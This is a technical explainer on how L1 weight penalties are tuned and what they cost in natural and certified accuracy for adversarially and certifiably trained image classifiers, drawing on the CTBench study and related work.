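Close to a given image, a ReLU network usually behaves like a linear classifier whose weights combine those of all the network's layers. These effective weights are the gradient of the margin with respect to the inputs, and a small ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by about ε times the L1 norm of this gradient. The closest counterpart to an L1 penalty on a linear classifier's weights is therefore a penalty on gradients. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that adding the L1 norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients for all the outputs, to the ordinary loss gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under an ℓ∞ attack.

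The sum of the absolute weights is a much less direct measure of sensitivity. If a network has two layers with one weight of 1 in each, changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raises their sum from 2 to 10.1, but the output stays the same. The sum also ignores cancellation. If an input has a weight of 3 for each of two classes, changing that input doesn't affect the difference between their scores, but an L1 penalty still counts both weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty overestimates the damage an attack can do, especially in deep networks, and that its coefficient has to be smaller than ε.

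Tightness measurements by Mao, Müller and colleagues suggest how large the overestimate can be. At 2/255, the interval calculated from absolute weights was about a thousand times wider than necessary for their PGD-trained network, but only about a quarter wider for their IBP-trained one. So absolute weights are a fairly good guide to sensitivity after IBP training, but a very poor one after adversarial training.

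The theory for deep networks is also weaker. Yin and colleagues prove that dependence on the input dimension persists if the only limit is on how much the layers can stretch a vector's ℓ2 length. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that limiting the sum of absolute weights in the first layer leaves only a logarithmic dependence, but this result uses a substitute loss that is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

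Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that controlling the complexity of a substitute loss doesn't bound the generalisation gap in the true loss. They give the first complexity bound for the true worst-case loss in deep networks. If each layer's L2 norm is limited, an ℓ∞ attack adds a factor of √d to the bound, where d is the number of inputs. Limiting the L1 norm of the weights into each neuron instead removes this factor, but the bound still grows with the size of every layer, including the input layer.

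These bounds are too loose to predict any real gap. An error rate can't exceed 1, but the bounds exceed a billion for VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the quantities in the bound to compare networks. Their adversarially trained networks consistently had larger weight norms than ordinarily trained ones. The largest network, VGG-19, had a gap of 58.90 points in adversarial accuracy after adversarial training and 10.45 points in natural accuracy after ordinary training.

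Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks may need large weights to fit attacked training images at all. If so, a penalty that narrows the generalisation gap may also prevent the network from fitting those images. In their experiments, stronger L2 weight decay improved generalisation but worsened performance on the training data, and at a coefficient of 0.01 training failed completely.

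## How is the L1 strength searched until training and validation performance match?

Mao and colleagues searched over magnitudes of the L1 penalty "until the train and validation performance roughly match". Their paper gives the training loss, and its appendix lists the values they tried and those they kept. But they don't define "performance" or say how close the match had to be.

### The training loss

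Every method in the benchmark uses a loss of the same form:

loss = (1 − ρ) × natural loss + ρ × robust loss + regularisation

The natural loss is the cross-entropy on unaltered images. The robust loss is the attack loss for PGD training and the IBP loss for IBP. ρ sets the balance between the natural and robust losses, and Mao and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The regularisation consists mainly of the L1 penalty, λ × Σ|w|. A second term, taken from earlier work, controls how many neurons are active. It applies only during the warm-up, when the perturbation radius grows from zero to its full training value.

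For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they chose ρ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶. After the warm-up, the full loss is therefore

0.1 × natural loss + 0.891 × attack loss + 0.009 × IBP loss + 0.000003 × Σ|w|

The L1 penalty applies only to the weights of linear and convolutional layers, not to their biases or to the parameters of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread across a batch of images. Training uses no weight decay.

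λ looks tiny because the sum it multiplies is so large. The benchmark's standard network, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. If 10 million weights had an average size of 0.01, Σ|w| would be 100,000. The smallest positive λ in the search, 10⁻⁶, would then add 0.1 to the loss, and the largest, 5 × 10⁻⁵, would add 5. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3.

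These figures give only a rough idea of how strong the penalty is. In CNN7, batch normalisation follows every layer except the last. Halving all the weights in one of these layers halves that layer's share of the penalty but barely changes the function the network computes, because batch normalisation scales the layer's outputs back to the same spread. The penalty can therefore fall a long way without the network becoming any simpler. The network becomes simpler only when some weights shrink relative to others.

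The effect of λ also depends on the optimiser. Mao and colleagues use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. If a weight has almost no effect on the rest of the loss, nearly all of its gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam moves it toward zero at close to the full learning rate, however small λ is. At their initial learning rate of 0.0005, a weight of 0.01 would reach zero in about 20 updates. Raising λ mainly makes the penalty outweigh the rest of the loss for more weights.

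### The search step by step

Put together, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Choose a dataset, a perturbation radius and a training method.
2. Pick a value of λ. The listed grid is 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times 10⁻⁶. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it also includes 3 × 10⁻⁶, because De Palma and colleagues had used that value.
3. Train the network from scratch on the full schedule.
4. If the method offers no usable measure for choosing a checkpoint, average the network's weights over the last part of training.
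5. Compare performance on the training and validation images. If the network does much better on the training images, increase λ and train again.
6. Stop when the two roughly match, and certify the resulting network.

The order of steps 2 to 5 is partly a guess, because Mao and colleagues don't say which λ they started from or whether they lowered it when the penalty was too strong.

The schedule differs between settings:

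| Dataset and radius | Warm-up (epochs) | Total (epochs) | Learning rate drops at epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 70 | 50 and 60 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 | 160 | 120 and 140 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 120 | 240 | 200 and 220 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 160 | 120 and 140 |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, one epoch of ordinary training comes before the warm-up. The appendix gives two warm-up lengths for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and none for 2/255, so the table lists the shorter one under 2/255 as an assumption. Each drop divides the learning rate by five.

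λ was not the only setting under search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the appendix lists seven values of λ, four of ρ, three training radii and three values of α, which makes 252 combinations. Kaulen and colleagues put the cost of the search at up to 250 evaluations. One such MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so the full grid would need more than 100 days of computing before anyone certified a single image. Mao and colleagues say that they used their own judgement to narrow the search where they could.

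They don't say whether they chose λ together with the other settings or after fixing them. The order could affect the result, because Kaulen and colleagues found that the best networks depend on complex interactions between settings. For instance, a larger α constrains the weights more, so the network might need a smaller L1 penalty.

The averaging in step 4 is called stochastic weight averaging. Mao and colleagues used it for MTL-IBP, and the README for their code includes an example in which averaging starts after epoch 150. Averaging probably did little to narrow the gap or reduce the λ needed for a match. It is meant to improve generalisation, but according to the README it usually doesn't improve test accuracy.

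### The L1 weights they chose

The benchmark covers two adversarial and six certified training methods. Besides PGD, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, it includes:

- EDAC, a more recent adversarial training method designed to generalise better than PGD.
- CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the final output.
- TAPS, which uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
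- STAPS, which applies TAPS to the small box from SABR.

The table gives the chosen λ in millionths (10⁻⁶):

| Dataset and radius | PGD | EDAC | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
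| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

In every row, the L1 penalty for PGD training is at least as large as for any certified method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its λ is 4 to 20 times theirs. The matching rule should produce this pattern if adversarially trained networks overfit more than certified ones, whose weights are already restricted by interval bounds.

The penalties are also largest on TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. PGD and MTL-IBP both use the largest λ in the grid there, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a larger value might have brought training and validation performance closer together.

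For MTL-IBP, the L1 penalty λ is larger where the IBP loss weight α is smaller. λ is 3×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵ in the three settings where α is between 0.01 and 0.05, and 1×10⁻⁶ or 0 where α is 0.5. SABR fits this pattern less well. Its propagated box was smallest relative to the training radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, yet its L1 penalty there was only the smallest positive value.

The PGD values for CIFAR-10 are harder to explain. The L1 penalty for PGD training was 20 times as large at 2/255 as at 8/255, although Wei and colleagues found much less robust overfitting at 2/255. If the penalty had been set to counteract robust overfitting, it should have been larger at 8/255. CNN7 may fit even the training images poorly at 8/255, which would leave little gap between training and validation performance to close. Or the search may have compared natural accuracy, for which the gap can be quite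 different.

All six certified methods have a λ of 0 at 8/255, although the listed grid doesn't include 0. Mao and colleagues must have tried it, since their later comparison of penalties for IBP includes a network trained without a penalty in every setting. A λ of 0 would fit the matching rule if the networks had no substantial gap between training and validation performance without the penalty, but it would also fit a search that kept the most accurate network.

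### Which performance has to match?

"Performance" could mean the loss, natural accuracy, adversarial accuracy or certified accuracy. For an adversarially trained network, the choice of metric could change the L1 strength λ considerably, because the gap between training and validation can be several times as large for adversarial accuracy as for natural accuracy. A penalty that closes the gap in natural accuracy might leave much of the gap in adversarial accuracy.

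Certified accuracy raises a further problem, because the result depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 with two fast, incomplete methods and with MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on branch and bound:

| Training method | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
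| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The more often MN-BaB certifies one of the six networks, the less often IBP does. This is expected for MTL-IBP, because the IBP loss makes up less than 1% of the weighted average it trains on. Training therefore does little to keep the network's intervals narrow over the full radius, so a proof has to come from splitting the problem into cases, as MN-BaB does.

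A gap measured with IBP would therefore be almost meaningless for this network. If IBP certified 1% of the training images, the gap would be about 0.4 points, even if natural accuracy were 10 points higher on the training images than on the validation images. The search would stop at once, without an L1 penalty, because training and validation performance would seem to match. The same measure would be reasonable for the network trained with plain IBP, since IBP certifies nearly as many images there as the complete verifier does.

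The choice between complete verifiers makes much less difference. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another complete verifier, and got different results on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. They have since made α,β-CROWN the default verifier in their code.

Complete verification is too slow to guide the whole search. Certifying all the training images would take about 16 days for a single MTL-IBP network, as estimated earlier. Certifying a random sample of 1,000 training images would take about 7.5 hours at the same pace and would estimate the network's certified accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a large gap, but not to tell a gap of 1 point from none.

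A shorter time limit for each image would reduce verification time further. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the set of best networks stayed the same.

They also tested how well a fast verifier, CROWN, can replace a complete one when ranking settings for the same training method. CROWN uses linear bounds throughout the network. For ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two verifiers' certified accuracies was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For twelve MTL-IBP networks at 8/255, it was 0.98. These networks had already passed a selection based on fast verification, and comparing such similar candidates tends to lower the correlation. Even so, a fast verifier seems much more reliable at the larger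 radius than at the smaller one.

So the matching rule probably used natural accuracy, adversarial accuracy, a training loss or a fast certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues' README explains how to train, select and certify networks but doesn't describe the matching rule. It does link to the trained networks and their training settings, so anyone could measure natural and adversarial accuracy on the training images and see which matches its validation value at the chosen λ.

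### How training performance is measured

Even when training and validation are compared on the same kind of accuracy, the gap can look too small if the training accuracy is the one recorded during training. Training programs usually measure it on the images the network is currently learning from, which are augmented for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues add a border of 2 pixels to each image, crop a random region of the original size and flip it left to right half the time. The 25 crop positions and two orientations give 50 versions of each image, only one of which is the original. For TinyImageNet the border is 4 pixels, which gives 162 versions. They use no augmentation on MNIST.

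Validation images are normally not augmented. Augmentation can cut off part of an image's subject at the edge, so accuracy is likely to be lower on augmented training images than on the originals. Suppose a network classifies 85% of the original training images correctly, 80% of the augmented ones and 79% of the validation images. The gap between training and validation accuracy is 6 points on the original images, but only 1 point if the training accuracy is taken from the training log, which records accuracy on augmented images. A search that used the logged accuracy could stop at too small a λ.

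The perturbation radius can have a similar effect. Mao and colleagues trained SABR and STAPS at 3/255 for evaluation at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and trained every method at 0.2 for evaluation at 0.1 on MNIST. A network withstands fewer attacks at a larger radius, so it would appear to overfit less than it does if the training figure came from the larger radius and the validation figure from the smaller one.

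Batch normalisation adds a smaller complication, because the same network can give slightly different outputs in training and testing. The mean and spread used for normalisation come from the current batch during training, but Mao and colleagues compute them from the whole training set for testing.

One can avoid all these problems by saving the network and evaluating it on the training and validation images without augmentation, using the same radius, attack or verifier, and normalisation statistics for both. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they did this or took the training figures from their logs.

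### Matching and the "best" settings

A "rough" match could mean a gap of 1 point or 5. Across three random seeds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard deviation was 0.72 points for IBP's natural accuracy and 0.68 for its certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main experiments, so a difference of less than about a point between two values of λ could easily be noise. The grid is also coarse, with most neighbouring values differing by a factor of 2 or 2.5, so the gap might go from clearly too large to negligible in a single step.

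More basically, the goal of the search is ambiguous. Mao and colleagues call the settings in their appendix the "best" ones and say that they aimed for the highest certified accuracy, with any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. That goal can conflict with the matching rule. Suppose one λ leaves a gap of 5 points between training and validation and gives a certified accuracy of 64%, while a larger λ reduces the gap to 1 point and certified accuracy to 62%. Under the matching rule, one would choose the larger λ, even though the smaller one gives higher certified accuracy.

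The final λ seems to have been chosen for its certified accuracy, at least for IBP, since it had the highest certified accuracy or tied for it in all five settings of the comparison above. Kaulen and colleagues likewise describe the benchmark's tuning as a grid search for certified accuracy alone. The matching rule could still have been used to find the order of magnitude of λ, with certified accuracy then used to choose between a few nearby values. The phrase "magnitude search" fits this reading, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

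Kaulen and colleagues tune λ as one of many settings, without requiring training and validation performance to match. Their search trains 100 networks in each of three runs and keeps those with the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy. The search software is part of *CTRAIN*, RWTH Aachen University's library for certified training. In the library's CIFAR-10 example, the search scores each candidate on a validation set, and the user then evaluates the chosen network on a separate test set. The search doesn't use training accuracy to choose a network, so it can select one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy if that network does well on the validation images.

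## What does the tuning cost in natural and certified accuracy?

For networks trained with plain IBP, a well-chosen L1 penalty lowers natural accuracy very little and changes certified accuracy by less than a point, and some of that change may be chance. Too strong a penalty lowers natural accuracy by over two points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The penalty was only one part of the retuning in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, and the retuning as a whole had larger effects. At 2/255, it mostly raised certified accuracy while lowering natural accuracy.

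### The L1 penalty on its own

Mao and colleagues compared penalties only for IBP. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, both in percent. λ is in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Dataset and radius | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 98.21 | 98.84 / 98.22 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.85 / 98.13 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 93.56 | 98.54 / 93.82 | 98.51 / 93.66 | 98.40 / 93.76 | – |
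| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.81 / 55.45 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 66.15 / 55.01 | 65.41 / 54.11 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.31 / 34.36 | – | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.68 / 19.04 | – | 26.26 / 19.82 | 26.37 / 19.80 | 26.77 / 19.82 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the smallest penalty lowered natural accuracy by 0.32 points and raised certified accuracy by 0.54. Each further increase in λ lowered both. At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, natural accuracy was 2.40 points lower than with no penalty, and certified accuracy was 1.34 points lower.

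At 8/255, the only penalty in the comparison lowered certified accuracy by 0.92 points and natural accuracy by 0.20 points. That would make sense if IBP networks already underfit at this radius.

TinyImageNet is the only setting where both accuracies clearly rose. Certified accuracy rose by 0.78 points at λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then levelled off, while natural accuracy kept rising and was 1.09 points higher at λ = 10⁻⁵. TinyImageNet has few training images per class, so it is also the setting where reducing overfitting can help most.

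The effects on MNIST are tiny. At radius 0.1, the best penalty added 0.05 points of certified accuracy, or 5 images out of 10,000. At radius 0.3, it added 0.26 points with no loss of natural accuracy.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a tuned penalty can improve certified accuracy "in most cases, especially for small perturbation sizes". The CIFAR-10 results fit the claim about small perturbations, but on MNIST the gain was larger at the larger radius. Gains in most cases are weak evidence that the penalty works, because in four of the five settings they compared three penalised networks with a single unpenalised one. If λ made no difference, the best of those four networks would still be a penalised one three times out of four. Across all five settings, chance alone would produce an apparent gain in about 3.5, and they found a gain in four.

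### Which changes stand out from chance?

Two networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds start from different weights and see the images in a different order, so they end with different accuracies. Mao and colleagues measured this variation by training each method with three seeds. Their averages and standard deviations for IBP, presumably at the chosen λ, are:

| Dataset and radius | Chosen λ (10⁻⁶) | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
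|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 98.86 ± 0.06 | 98.25 ± 0.03 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 98.55 ± 0.02 | 93.82 ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1 | 66.85 ± 0.72 | 55.32 ± 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 48.74 ± 0.23 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 10 | 26.40 ± 0.45 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |

The gain of 0.54 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is smaller than the standard deviation of a single run, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 times that. The unpenalised network, at 55.45%, also did slightly better than the average of the three penalised ones. So there is no good evidence that the penalty improved certified accuracy in this setting.

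Using the same seed for every λ probably doesn't remove much of this noise, because training takes a different path once the penalty changes the weights. Kaulen and colleagues add that training on GPUs is not fully deterministic, so two runs with the same seed and settings can differ noticeably.

Because three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, two single runs would have to differ by about six standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. No change in the L1 comparison clearly passes this test, so the best remaining evidence is whether several runs agree.

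On that basis, the gain in certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is the most convincing. All three penalised networks scored between 19.80% and 19.82%, and the average over three seeds was 19.87%. The unpenalised network scored about four standard deviations lower, but it was trained only once. The small gain on MNIST at 0.3 also looks real, because all three penalised networks beat the unpenalised one and the three-seed average agrees with the best of them.

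The loss of accuracy from a strong penalty on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is probably real too. Natural accuracy fell with every increase in λ, and four unrelated results would come out in that order only once in 24 times. The loss at 8/255 is less certain, because the unpenalised network there was a standard deviation better than the average for its settings. Relative to that average, the penalty lowered certified accuracy by 0.63 points instead of 0.92.

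These results are limited evidence about the other certified methods. IBP constrains the weights more than those methods do, so it should need an L1 penalty least, but Mao and colleagues give no comparable figures for SABR, MTL-IBP or the rest.

### Settings that suit one seed

Tuning a network's settings with one seed partly selects settings that happen to do well with that seed. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports single runs, but for IBP it also repeats the final training with ten seeds. The reported results for its two MNIST networks, 74% and 86.8%, were each the best of the ten. The paper notes that this was to be expected, because the tuning had used the same seed as the reported runs. By luck alone, both results would be the best about once in a hundred times.

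The same bias appears in Mao and colleagues' main results, which come from a single seed. Of the 30 certified accuracies, for six certified methods in five settings, 23 are higher than the average over three seeds. The difference is usually small, about 0.2 points on average for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but it reaches 0.67 points for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is more than the apparent gain from the L1 penalty in that setting.

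Kaulen and colleagues found the same thing when they retrained their best networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds. Some settings that had looked optimal, which they call "lucky", turned out worse than others in both natural and certified accuracy. They count a difference from earlier work as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. That threshold is too low for IBP at 2/255, where Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.68.

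### CTBench against earlier published results

Mao and colleagues also compare their fully tuned networks with the best results from earlier papers. The table gives the change in percentage points, again with natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +0.65 / +3.14 | −0.43 / +0.31 | +0.85 / +1.95 |
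| CROWN-IBP | −3.92 / +3.14 | +1.96 / −0.79 | +2.82 / +4.21 |
| SABR | −1.38 / +0.77 | +0.33 / +0.21 | +1.73 / +0.50 |
| TAPS | −0.65 / −0.29 | +0.20 / +0.15 | +0.30 / +0.76 |
| STAPS | −2.71 / +1.23 | −1.33 / +0.46 | +1.65 / +0.15 |
| MTL-IBP | −1.29 / +1.17 | +0.93 / −0.03 | −1.59 / +1.64 |

On MNIST, certified accuracy changed by −0.01 to +0.92 points. Across all 30 comparisons, certified accuracy rose in 26, while natural accuracy rose in only 16.

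The loss of natural accuracy is clearest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it affected five of the six methods. MTL-IBP fell from 80.11% to 78.82% natural accuracy and rose from 63.24% to 64.41% certified accuracy, so out of 10,000 images it now classifies 129 fewer correctly and certifies 117 more. This trade follows from Mao and colleagues' decision to maximise certified accuracy, and whether it is an improvement depends on what the network is for. It was largely avoidable, since Kaulen and colleagues later tuned for both and trained an MTL-IBP network with 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy.

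On TinyImageNet, tuning improved both natural and certified accuracy for five of the six methods, which suggests that the earlier networks were badly tuned.

Older methods gained more from the retuning than newer ones. IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose by 3.14 points and MTL-IBP's by 1.17, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer methods' lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15.

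Some of these changes are also within the noise. Mao and colleagues say that most of their improvements exceed three standard deviations. For certified accuracy, the three-seed averages beat the earlier results by more than three standard deviations in 15 of the 30 comparisons, but never on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There, four of the six averages are below the earlier figures, IBP's is practically equal, and only STAPS's is clearly higher. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, averaging reduces the certified gain from 1.17 to 0.76 points, about two standard deviations, while the natural loss remains 1.20 points, more than seven, so the loss is better established than the gain.

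Comparing an average with the earlier results is a little unfair to the benchmark. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best run, which on average is about 0.85 standard deviations too high. But *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), the source of the earlier IBP results, gives the average and standard deviation of five runs for this architecture. It also lists the best run, because previous papers reported their main results without repeats.

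### Why nobody can divide up the changes

Mao and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell how much the L1 penalty, their corrections to batch normalisation and other settings each contributed to the change.

Their main reason is that the corrections allowed settings that earlier programs could not use. In batch normalisation, some earlier programs used a different mean and spread for the attack than for the natural loss within the same update. The two losses in effect came from slightly different networks, so those programs could not train on a mixture of them and had to keep ρ, the weight of the robust loss, at 1. Mao and colleagues compute the mean and spread once per batch and use them for everything, so they could lower ρ. At small radii, this sometimes improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin. The improvement depends on both the correction and the new value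 of ρ, so it cannot be divided between them.

The earlier results are also hard to use as a baseline. They are the best of several runs, so retraining with the original code rarely reproduces the published numbers.

Mao and colleagues give one example, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in their program, and tuning raised this to 93.8%. The new program seems to have added 0.08 points and the tuning about 0.6.

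In another experiment, they used settings tuned in their own program to train a smaller, five-layer network in both that program and an earlier one, apparently also on MNIST at 0.3. IBP reached 92.88% certified accuracy in the new program and 81.81% in the old one, a gap of 11 points, whereas switching programs had made almost no difference with the old settings. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the gaps were only 1.75 and 1.04 points. The two experiments used different networks, but they show why a single figure for the program's effect would mean little.

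With the other settings as Mao and colleagues chose them, IBP made most of its gain in certified accuracy without the L1 penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network without the penalty beat the earlier certified accuracy by 2.60 points, and the penalty added at most 0.54. On TinyImageNet, the corresponding figures are 1.17 and 0.78 points.

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the weight on the IBP loss, α, is a likelier cause of any difference in natural accuracy than λ, which is the same in the benchmark as in the paper that introduced the method. That paper set α to 0.004, and the benchmark sets it to 0.01. A larger α generally lowers natural accuracy.

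### The computing cost of trying six penalties

The L1 penalty adds almost no computation to a training step. Tuning takes time because each λ requires training and certifying a new network. The table shows the estimated hours needed to try all six values on Mao and colleagues' standard grid with a single graphics processor, based on their times for MTL-IBP.

| Dataset and radius | Training six networks | Certifying one network | Total, certifying only the chosen network | Total, certifying all six |
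|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 23 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60 | 75 | 135 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37 | 16 | 52 | 130 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 250 | 1 | 251 | 259 |

The two totals correspond to two ways of choosing λ. If the search stops when natural or adversarial accuracy roughly matches on training and validation images, only the final network needs certification, and the total for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is between five and six days. If the search looks for the highest certified accuracy with a complete verifier, it has to certify every network, and the total rises to about three weeks. On TinyImageNet the two methods take nearly the same time, because training accounts for almost all of it.

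The compute time also depends on the training method. Six IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 take 20 hours to train, but certifying all of them would bring the total to about ten days. STAPS on TinyImageNet would take about 23 days for training alone.

These estimates assume one run per λ, which isn't enough to detect small effects. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard deviation is 0.68 points. About 25 networks with the penalty and 25 without it would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.54 points at the 5% level. Training and fully certifying all 50 would take about 82 days. For IBP, the method's own bounds certify nearly as many images as the complete verifier does, so using them instead would shorten the experiment to about a week, nearly all of it training.

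## Is a closed gap between training and validation performance a sound target?

A closed gap is not a sound goal in itself, because a network can do equally badly on both sets. Suppose one network scores 60% on training images and 50% on validation images, while another scores 42% on both. Strictly following the matching rule would mean keeping the second, although the first is better on new images. The rule has worked better as a rough guide to the size of λ, since a later search that ignored the gap mostly found similar or smaller values.

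### Where validation performance peaks

By definition,

validation performance = training performance − gap

Raising λ usually lowers both training performance and the gap. Validation performance improves as long as the gap falls faster than training performance, and gets worse once training performance falls faster. It peaks where the two fall at the same rate, and the gap need not be zero there.

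An invented example contains the two networks above:

| L1 penalty | Training accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 46 | 44 |
| Weak | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Moderate | 73 | 20 | 53 |
| Strong | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Very strong | 42 | 0 | 42 |

The moderate penalty is the best of the five, and it leaves a gap of 20 points. Switching to the strong penalty narrows the gap by 10 points but lowers training accuracy by 13 points, so validation accuracy drops by 3.

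When training and validation performance match exactly, the regularisation strength λ is often already too large. As λ increases, the gap tends to level off near zero while training performance keeps falling. From then on, validation performance falls by almost as much as training performance.

Closing the gap would not reduce validation accuracy if the penalty removed only memorisation. Suppose a network has learned general features that classify half of all images correctly, and has also memorised another 40% of its training images. Its accuracy is 90% in training and 50% in validation. Removing only the memorised part would lower training accuracy to 50% and leave validation accuracy unchanged, or raise it if the memorisation had been harmful. The matching rule works well to the extent that an L1 penalty removes memorisation before it removes anything useful.

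In certified training, the rule could also stop the tuning too early. If the penalty narrows the interval bounds, certified accuracy on the training images may rise with λ, at least at first. Validation accuracy could then keep improving after the gap closes, so the best λ would be larger than the first one that closes it.

The best λ also depends on whether certified or natural accuracy matters more. Dropout, for example, narrowed SortNet's gap and raised its certified accuracy on test images, but lowered its natural accuracy. The size of the gap doesn't show whether that was a good trade.

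### Penalties strong enough to close the gap

Rice and colleagues ran the most direct test of strong penalties, although their aim was to prevent robust overfitting, not to find a rule for matching training and validation performance. They adversarially trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with λ set to 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³.

The best value was 5 × 10⁻⁵, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. It gave a robust test error of 48.6% at the best checkpoint and 53.0% at the end, so the network still showed clear robust overfitting. At the two largest values, the decline in performance disappeared and the training and test curves appeared to match. But these networks performed far worse, and Rice and colleagues describe their performance as "severely hurt". Following the matching rule strictly would have meant choosing one of them.

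L2 penalties had much the same effect. Rice and colleagues tried coefficients from 5 × 10⁻⁴, a common setting for weight decay, up to 5. The larger ones made test performance match training performance, but they also led to a higher final robust error.

Their figures for the best L2 coefficient are inconsistent. The main table, including in the published ICML version, gives a final robust error of 55.2%, a best of 46.4% and a difference of "55.2", which must be a misprint. A table in the appendix gives a final error of 51.4%, the same best error and a difference of 8.8 points. That difference fits a final error of 55.2%, since 55.2 − 46.4 = 8.8. But the text describes the L2 penalty as the best explicit regulariser, which fits only 51.4%, because the L1 penalty reached 53.0%. The coefficient itself is 5 × 10⁻³ in a caption but 5 × 10⁻² in the text.

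Judging whether the penalties helped at all requires a comparison with a network of the same kind trained without them. Rice and colleagues give the best robust error of such a network, 46.7%, but their tables don't list its final error. Two other groups trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and reported both figures as adversarial accuracy, shown in the table as robust error. Their attacks were not identical, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

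| Training | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ (Rice and colleagues) | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| L2 penalty, best coefficient (Rice and colleagues) | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (Rice and colleagues) | 46.7 | – |
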